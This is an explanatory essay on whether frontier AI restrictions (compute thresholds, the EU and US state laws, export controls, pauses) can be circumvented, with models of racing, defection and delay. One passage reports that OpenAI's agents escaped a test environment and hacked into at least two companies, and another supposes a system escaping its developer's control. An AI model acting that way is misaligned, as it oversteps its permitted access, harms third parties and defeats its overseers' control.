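# Can Competing Developers Circumvent Restrictions on Powerful AI?

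## What the rules on powerful AI are and how a rule can fail

Restrictions on powerful AI are laws, trade controls and international agreements that limit who may build the most capable AI models or impose duties on those who do. Most now in force date from 2022 or later. A common objection is that they cannot work because so many companies and states stand to gain from a stronger model that at least one will break the rules, work around them or carry on where they do not apply. How far this is true depends on the rule and on what counts as failure.

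### Making a frontier model, and why the law counts operations

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains such models. The developer buys or rents tens of thousands of specialised chips, houses them in data centres, and collects large amounts of text, code and images. During training, the model predicts pieces of this data, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers, also known as weights) to make its predictions slightly better. Later rounds of training reward it for following instructions and finishing tasks. A developer can release a model by selling access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, or by publishing the weights. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable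 hardware can run or modify it, and nobody can recall it. Developers also keep some models for their own use and release them late or never.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The figure 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, recurs in American law. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At the lower rate, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations.

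Some rules on powerful AI use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Nobody uses that much compute by accident, and a developer can work out beforehand whether it will cross the threshold. A model's capabilities are much harder to determine in advance. According to *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is on the market, so the Act starts from training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

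The approximation has become less accurate since. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that it suited a period when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations. More of a model's capability now comes after training, from letting it reason longer or try an answer many times, from software that gives it tools and memory, and from compression that lets capable models run on consumer machines. Ansari would still keep the thresholds as a first screen.

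### Three kinds of restriction

Most AI law consists of duties on companies, such as publishing a safety plan, testing the model, reporting accidents, and allowing audits. Regulators or courts enforce these duties against firms with offices or customers in their jurisdiction.

Export controls restrict access to hardware. A government forbids the sale of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain foreign buyers to try to hold back developers it has no direct authority over. The United States has done this with China since 2022.

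Limits agreed between states would bind governments. Each government would have to restrain the developers in its territory and convince the others that it had. No such limit on AI training exists yet, but there are detailed proposals for one.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the field more finely, into seven stages from chip designers to end users. They warn that rules become less targeted the further up this chain they apply. A ban on selling chips, for example, stops harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

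### The rules as they stand in December 2026

| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
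| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| US federal review, Executive Order 14409 | The developer's own choice | Voluntary, since June 2026 | None |
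| China, generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in China | In force since August 2023 | Penalties under general cybersecurity and data laws |

None of these rules limits how much compute a developer may use. A company that meets its duties may train as large a model as it can afford, so the debate over circumvention is partly about rules that do not exist yet.

The EU has gone furthest. Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act pages, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of these models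 must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. Under *Article 101*, also on the European Commission's pages, a provider can be fined for intentionally or negligently infringing the rules, withholding documents, or refusing access to the model for an evaluation.

Those duties carried no penalties for the first year. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the separate rules on high-risk uses of AI but did not change these powers. Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by Lawfare, cites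 a report by the group Pour Demain that found the projected staffing and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate for future enforcement.

The three American state laws closely resemble one another, and California's came first. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The laws place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose corporate group took in more than $500 million the year before.

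The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to over a billion dollars of damage. These developers must also send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

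Some of the drafting is loose. The developer writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that crosses the compute threshold must publish and report but faces no comparable fine for failing to do so.

Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York does, under a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the bill's text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the auditor gets the unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy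 of the report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

For a company with $100 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU penalty is $3 billion, while the largest single penalty in New York or Illinois is $3 million, or 0.003% of revenue. If a company that large obeys the state laws, it presumably has some reason other than the fine.

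No federal statute places comparable safety duties on frontier developers. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review in which developers give federal agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier plan had envisaged 90 days, and the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, according to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq. President Trump had been due to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back over worries about American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Competition can therefore weaken a rule before anyone has had a chance to get round it. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published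 it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

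The federal government has meanwhile worked against state legislation. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress has three major proposals for binding federal rules, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

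China's domestic rules apply to AI services offered to the public and set no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers whose products could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. They also hold providers responsible for unlawful content. The measures exempt technology that a developer builds but does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover a very large training run for internal use.

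### Four ways a rule can fail

A hypothetical country, Norland, forbids anyone on its territory to train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP. Aster, a company there, wants a model that would take 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train.

*Evasion* is breaking a rule in secret. Aster trains the model anyway, in an undeclared data centre, and tells the regulator that the run took 9 × 10^26 operations.

*Avoidance* is keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, which most people call using a loophole. Say that Norland's law counts every training run separately. Aster does the work as five runs of 8 × 10^26, each picking up where the last one stopped. It ends up with the model that the law was meant to prevent, and every form it filed was true. (The New York and Illinois legislators saw this one coming: their definitions add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run.)

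*Displacement* occurs when a restricted activity moves to people or places that the rule does not bind. For example, Aster could take the project to a country without a limit, or it could stay at home and obey while a foreign rival trains the model instead.

A rule fails through *obsolescence* when technical change makes the dangerous activity possible outside the rule's scope. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. Aster's model would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP after one year, 10^27 after two and 5 × 10^26 after three, well inside the limit. Aster would not have hidden anything, stretched a definition or relocated. In a steeper example from Ansari, a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24 because the model does far more computing each time it answers.

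A rule can also fail through repeal, without any developer circumventing it. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but a later president revoked it.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Inspectors, whistleblower protections and heavy fines help against evasion but not against a company that has moved abroad. To close a loophole, legislators must redraft the definition or give a regulator discretion to look beyond it, as the European Commission can with its power to designate models. Displacement shrinks when a rule covers more territory or applies based on where a model is used. New York's act, for example, covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, regardless of where it was trained. To keep a rule from becoming obsolete, a government needs a threshold that someone keeps revising, or a trigger other than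 training compute.

These fixes can also undermine one another. If Norland responds to falling costs by cutting its limit tenfold, the law will cover many more firms, and inspectors will have many more places to check. If Norland raises the fines, Aster will have more reason to leave.

Evidence of one kind of failure is therefore poor evidence of the others. When smugglers evade an export control by carrying banned chips across a border, their success shows how hard it is to police small, valuable goods. It is weak evidence of whether a large American company would lie to an auditor in Illinois, where the state's attorney general could easily pursue it. The record also undercounts evasion. Companies usually use loopholes or relocate openly, so lawyers and journalists can count those cases, but successful evasion goes undetected. The number of known evasions is only a minimum, and a company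 with a clean record may have either followed the rules or hidden its violations well.

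## The case that many competing developers will defeat any restriction

The argument that restrictions on powerful AI will fail is about thirty years older than restrictions such as compute thresholds and chip export controls. Most of the people who first made it were arguing against bans on whole fields of technology. Later writers have applied the same reasoning to much narrower rules, which it fits less well.

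### From Vinge to the debate over a pause

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this argument briefly in *Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought that progress towards it would continue even if every government feared it. Advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages, he argued, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Vinge did not say how many competitors there would be or consider what a government might do to one that went ahead.

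The argument gained a specific target in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that these technologies threatened to make humans an endangered species. His proposal became known as relinquishment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but rejected the remedy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called giving up technological progress "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He also argued that nanotechnology had no central programme to shut down, because it was coming out of many projects with different goals, and that a broad ban would push the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people.

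Kurzweil accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted surveillance. Citing him against a duty to publish a safety plan extends his argument well beyond what he claimed.

The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle had been less accommodating in an interview that June, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, saying that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". He argued that if 99.99% of people comply, the other 0.01% will develop the technology. Another reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, cites nuclear weapons technology, which spread although it was terrifying and relatively easy to detect. It argues that coercive enforcement would only turn a utopian fantasy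 into a dystopia.

By the mid-2010s the argument had moved on to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with AGI and the objections to them. Two of the objectors, the legal scholar John McGinnis and the economist James Miller, argue that AGI would be easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons because they think it needs much less infrastructure. They also expect an arms race, since a country that limits its own research may give others a reason to hurry. Miller fears that a country losing the race might start a nuclear war. Although every nation has an interest in avoiding that, he thinks cheating would be so easy that most would break a treaty limiting AGI research.

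Sotala and Yampolskiy did not accept that regulation was hopeless. They saw no prospect of the world permanently giving up a technology as general as AGI, but they supported regulation because governments had managed to regulate many technologies internationally and an AGI arms race seemed like one of the worst possible outcomes. They also doubted that developers could work in secret, since advanced research tends to require large investments that somebody might notice.

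When a pause in AI development was seriously proposed in 2023, its critics worked out in more detail how it might fail. They predicted that illegal laboratories would train models on hardware in other countries, while legal ones would build models that fell just outside the definition of "frontier". The least cautious researchers would join companies in countries without a pause, where governments would welcome them. Training hardware would also keep getting cheaper and smaller, making enforcement harder each year.

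Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He considers the recipe for powerful AI very simple, and he sees no way to make authoritarian countries stop if companies in democracies did. He has an interest in this conclusion because a slowdown would restrict his own company. That is a reason to check his premises, though people with no company to protect hold much the same ones.

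### Falling costs and the growing regulator

Many proposals for strict limits assume that only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can build a dangerous model. If costs fall quickly, that assumption will not stay true. Suppose a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion to build today and the cost drops tenfold a year (the real rate is uncertain). After three years, the same capability would cost $1 million, which thousands of companies and universities could afford.

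As this capability takes less computing power and money to develop, a regulator that wants to keep it out of reach must extend its inspections from giant data centres to ordinary ones, and then to hardware other than specialised AI chips. It also needs the cooperation of every country where someone can spend a million dollars on development. Because there is no clear line between AI and other software, the regulator's remit could spread to much of computing.

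A regulator could instead watch only the most powerful models of the day and stop restricting older capabilities, on the theory that stronger systems will limit the harm weaker ones can do. The number of regulated firms then stays small as long as the leaders keep advancing. But if the rule caps the leaders' capabilities, other firms will reach the same cap one after another, and the regulator will have to oversee the many firms it was trying to avoid. Even a rule that controlled only who builds models and how, without limiting capabilities, would need authority over many countries. International bodies have mostly been able to criticize governments but seldom to compel them, and an agency able to do all this would look a lot like a world government.

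This last step is the weakest. Governments can each enforce a common rule in their own territory without a single authority over them all, and a rule that slows research might also slow the fall in costs that is supposed to defeat it. Still, a limit on a fixed capability needs more enforcement every year while costs keep falling, so a proposal that plans only for today's handful of developers omits most of the enforcement it would need.

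### Four premises

In these writings, to defect is to build what a rule forbids, whether secretly or in the open. The case against restrictions then needs four premises:

1. The gains from defecting are large.
2. Many actors are able to defect.
3. No rule reaches all of them.
4. One defector is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

Vinge argues for the first premise and largely assumes the others. Kurzweil uses the first three, arguing that AI development is an economic necessity, that it is spread across many projects, and that restrictions would drive it underground, where regulators could not see it. McGinnis and Miller rely on the first and third, and argue that rules fall short because of secrecy. Amodei also relies on the first and third, but he hardly needs the second because his argument requires only one authoritarian power to continue development. The argument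 from falling costs mainly concerns the second premise, but it also supports the third because enforcement is harder when there are more developers. Merkle relies almost entirely on the fourth.

The first two premises conflict, because no developer has both the largest gains from defecting and a large number of competitors. The gains are greatest at the frontier, where very few developers can compete. Actors become numerous only some way behind the frontier, where a defector gets a model that others already have.

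Hardware complicates the third premise. Sotala and Yampolskiy survey several proposals, including one by the writer Gwern Branwen, who notes that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which nobody could build in secret. Regulators might therefore be able to find every factory even if they could not find every developer. The programmer Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing more powerful processors but later decided that no one could effectively restrict hardware.

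### How the odds change with the number of developers

Suppose each of n developers breaks a rule with probability p in a given year, and no developer's choice affects another's. Each developer complies with probability 1 − p, so all of them comply with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one breaks the rule with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each developer has an independent 5% chance of breaching the restriction, the chance of at least one breach is about 23% with five developers and 92% with fifty. To keep it at 23% with fifty developers, a regulator would have to reduce each one's probability to about 0.5%. The risk also accumulates over time. If five developers each have a fresh 5% chance every year, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is 92%. The 5% is illustrative, because nobody has measured this probability for frontier developers.

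However, breaches by developers under the same law are correlated. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the regulator is competent, in which case each developer has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, and a 20% chance that it is weak, in which case each has a 21% chance. Each developer's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one breach among fifty developers is 52%, compared with 92% if breaches were independent. The chance is lower because breaches are concentrated in the case where the regulator is weak.

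Deterrence changes p. If a regulator catches the first offender and punishes it heavily, the others will probably reconsider. But with only ten inspections a year, the regulator can visit each of five developers twice, or just ten of fifty developers once. Unless its budget grows with the industry, p rises with n and the simple formula is too optimistic.

Imitation makes each breach more damaging. Suppose that each developer has a 5% chance of breaking the rule unprompted, and that once anyone has done so, each of the rest has a 50% chance of following. Imitation doesn't change the chance of at least one breach, but among fifty developers it raises the expected number of rule-breakers from 2.5 to about 24. Miller describes something close to this when he expects each AGI developer to take a risk because somebody else might take it first, though his developers are responding to a breach they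 anticipate, not one that has already happened.

### The unilateralist's curse

This can happen even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that each want what is best for the world and could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one releases the aerosols and cools the planet. The country that acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate, which is also the estimate most likely to be too optimistic. The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay.

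In their model, an action has a true value V that nobody knows. Each agent estimates V with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful on balance, with V = −1, a single agent will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. By the formula above, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is then about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

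Frontier developers fit the description fairly well, since the one most confident in its safety work will tend to release first. But their errors are correlated, because they read the same research and hire from one another. They may all be wrong together, in which case even having only a few developers gives little protection.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests. When V is drawn from a standard normal distribution, two agents do best if each acts only on an estimate above 0.54, and for four agents the threshold rises to 1. Groups can also pool their information, take a vote or defer to existing law. American microbiologists took a similar approach in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until a conference could agree on guidelines. Deferring to national law may just shift the problem from agents to countries,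 because the most optimistic country is then the most likely to permit the activity, which could move there without anyone acting in bad faith.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. If a treaty limiting AI needs ratification by every major power, the power with the lowest opinion of it determines whether it takes effect. Including more countries extends the treaty's reach but also makes it more likely that one of them will block it.

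Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the reasoning behind the curse but thinks that in practice institutions usually contain the damage. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, because years of testing follow. He makes exceptions for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI to be all three. AI is more regulated now than it was in 2016.

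*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* discusses the case for unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. An employee who reports a secret training run would also be acting unilaterally. The more people a developer has to tell about the run, the more likely it is that one of them will report it, just as having more developers is supposed to make it more likely that one of them will break a restriction.

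### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI with no regulator. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

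A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions, so when µ is large, a team gains little by skipping them.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against this, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

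se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and ten teams choose 0.1, which gives a 90% chance. A team with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won.

Real teams know more than this. If each knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the best team and the runner-up matters, and the leader's safety level is that gap divided by e. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

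| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in that situation, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When capabilities are public, extra teams don't lower the risk, because they narrow the gap between the leader and the runner-up.

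The table is also relevant to rules that require developers to publish their models' capabilities. With two teams, moving from private to public knowledge lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when µ = 1, but raises it from 3% to 10% when µ = 5. Nobody knows which value of µ better describes AI.

The model supports the claim that competitors have reason to take risks, but it gives much less support to the claim that restrictions are useless, because it includes neither restrictions nor penalties for breaking them. Armstrong and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from it. They suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and having all teams agree to take more care than competition would allow. On their numbers, a rule that cut the field from five teams to two would usually be worth having, even though the two would keep racing.

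### When one defector is enough

Merkle's claim that 99.99% compliance is no better than none depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is a single system that escapes its developer's control and that nobody can then stop, forty-nine careful developers are no protection against the fiftieth. But the harm from models that give bad medical advice or help fraudsters adds up across developers, so if forty-nine out of fifty developers of equal size follow a good rule, 98% of users benefit. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois aim at larger disasters, but much of their benefit adds up in the same way, because each developer that manages its risks properly removes its own share of the total risk.

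If the risk is that a rival state gains a military lead, a superpower that ignores a limit could undo the whole agreement, while a start-up that does so may change very little.

Even for catastrophes, the effect of a ban depends on whether every developer's system adds risk or only the first one does. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, one reckless developer has a 20% chance, and only the reckless one ignores a ban. If all ten would otherwise have built their own systems, the ban lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 27% to 20%. If only the first system counts, and each developer was equally likely to build it, the ban raises the chance from 2.9% to 20%. Kurzweil and Merkle both feared that a ban would leave the field to the worst people in it. That would make a ban worse than no ban only if the technology is something like a race with one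 winner.

A defector must also have the resources to train the model. A training run of 10^26 operations takes three months on 30,000 H100s. Someone with 0.01% of those chips would have three, and the same run would take more than 2,600 years. If better methods and hardware made the same capability ten times cheaper every year, an equally small budget would be enough for a three-month run after four years. Merkle would count a ban that held for those four years as having had no effect, which is hard to accept unless the delay has no value.

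## The case that imperfect restrictions still slow dangerous development

People who defend imperfect restrictions judge a restriction by how much later, rarer or more expensive it makes the development it forbids. A ban that holds for four years and then collapses, for example, has still delayed that development by four years.

Grace (2022) made an influential statement of this view in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, written for readers who expected an AI catastrophe but had dismissed the idea of slowing down. She suspected them of treating any force above zero as unlimited, any delay that cannot last forever as no time at all, and any regulation that misses one dangerous project as worthless. She also noticed that they were enthusiastic about tackling the huge difficulties of making a superhuman machine safe, but had a "can't do attitude" toward the difficulties of slowing one down.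 She guessed that some attempts to slow AI would be worth making, but mainly wanted people to think before giving up.

More of the industry now takes slowing AI development seriously, though this doesn't show that a slowdown would hold. In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said that developers may have to pace AI so that society can adapt (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

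The case for imperfect restrictions rests on three claims: a rule that binds the few leading developers affects the most capable systems first; getting around it takes money, talent and time; and the resulting delay is valuable if somebody uses it for safety work or preparation.

### Reaching the leaders first

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of how to govern AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods that a government can count and withhold. A few firms dominate chip production, and the large data centres that house the chips draw enough power to be noticeable.

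Sastry and colleagues accept that better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken controls on compute every year. But they note that while matching a particular old model takes less and less compute, building the best model of the day has kept taking more. A rule for the largest users therefore becomes less effective at restricting old capabilities but can still restrict new ones, as long as bigger training runs still give better models.

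In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why the biggest spenders stay ahead. When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a given level of performance, but the biggest spender can also go further. That developer usually encounters new dangerous capabilities first, so overseeing the biggest spender addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". On tasks where performance has a ceiling, however, the leader stops advancing and the others catch up, as they do under a legal cap on capability, and the length of the delay becomes the important factor.

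Some dangers don't involve the leading developers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, under a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. Sastry and colleagues concede that rules on large-scale compute cannot reliably cover models this small.

### How long the followers need

Suppose a rule stops the leaders from building some capability, and the best-funded developer outside the rule can afford only 1/R of the training effort it would take today. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, through better algorithms, cheaper chips or both, that developer's budget goes g^t times as far after t years. It can build the capability once g^t = R, so the delay in years is

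t = log R / log g

| Efficiency gain the followers need (R) | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |

The rates are assumptions. For scale, Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. The cost of training other kinds of model may fall at a different rate.

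Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, R, tightening restrictions on the followers lengthens it only modestly. At g = 10, making the gap ten times wider adds one year, whether the gap was ten or a hundred to begin with. Slowing the rate of improvement, g, has a larger effect. With R at 100, lowering g from 10 to 3 roughly doubles the delay.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate the delay. If followers' budgets double every year, the delay shrinks from 4.2 years to 2.6. But followers need skilled staff and data as well as compute, and these may take them longer to find. The formula also assumes that they have to train the model themselves, so the delay ends as soon as someone publishes or steals the weights of a model that a leader has already built.

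### What it costs to get round a rule

The same table gives a rough estimate of how much a rule delays developers who can pay to evade it. If a developer must pay three times the normal rate for illicit computing, R is 3. That sets the developer back a year if efficiency triples annually, or about four months if it improves thirtyfold a year.

Evading restrictions creates practical problems as well as expense. A company with a secret training run cannot advertise for staff or show the model to investors, and any engineer it hires could report it. It also has trouble selling the model, which matters if it pays for its chips out of revenue. A government can do without customers and can punish people who talk, so this argument applies more strongly to companies than to states.

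Grace thinks people overrate the economic forces behind technology in general. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This shows that minor reasons can delay a valuable technology for a long time. The example is weaker evidence about AI, which already has the money and attention that penicillin lacked.

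Raising costs can also backfire later. Sastry and colleagues warn that a country cut off from advanced chips has more reason to build its own supply chain. They expect that to be extremely hard, but a country that succeeded could not be restricted by future chip controls either.

### Whether the extra time is worth having

A year of delay gives safety researchers and policymakers another year to work. During that year, relations between states may improve, or the public may change its mind as quickly as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. Grace adds that if the year's delay persuaded people, it could lead to further delay. Conversely, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability.

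But waiting has its own dangers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the risk of having a powerful system in use, which grows with every month, separately from the risk of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how far the frontier advances. Slower development adds months of the first risk and does not by itself reduce the second, so it helps only if safety research is reducing both in the meantime. In the model from a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an extra month does harm at every pace of research if nobody learns anything about safety during it.

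In Gan's main scenario, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If a developer spends all its compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The developer has 30 months available, because full-speed development takes 18 and its lead over a rival permits another 12. The plan is therefore possible on these numbers, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

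The timing of a pause also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reviews the 2023 pause debate, which produced the idea of a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, since researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. But it is hard to know when AI is about to become dangerous.

Critics in that debate also feared a "compute overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, developers could advance in one large jump instead of many small steps. Gan sees the same fact as an advantage. In the scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that has waited a year can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and give the rest to safety. It would only do so if some rule still applied after the pause. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve" that could serve this purpose. Governments would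 buy most of the leading chips and release them in stages, perhaps with a review every six months. They warn that whoever ran the reserve would hold a great deal of power.

### Whether the lead passes to someone worse

The most serious objection is that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so they may lose their lead without making the world safer. The same reasoning applies to countries. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

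One reply is that if the most careful developer is two years ahead, it can wait almost two years and still build powerful AI first. However, it would have to know the size of its lead, and a cautious developer would wait much less time than its lead allows.

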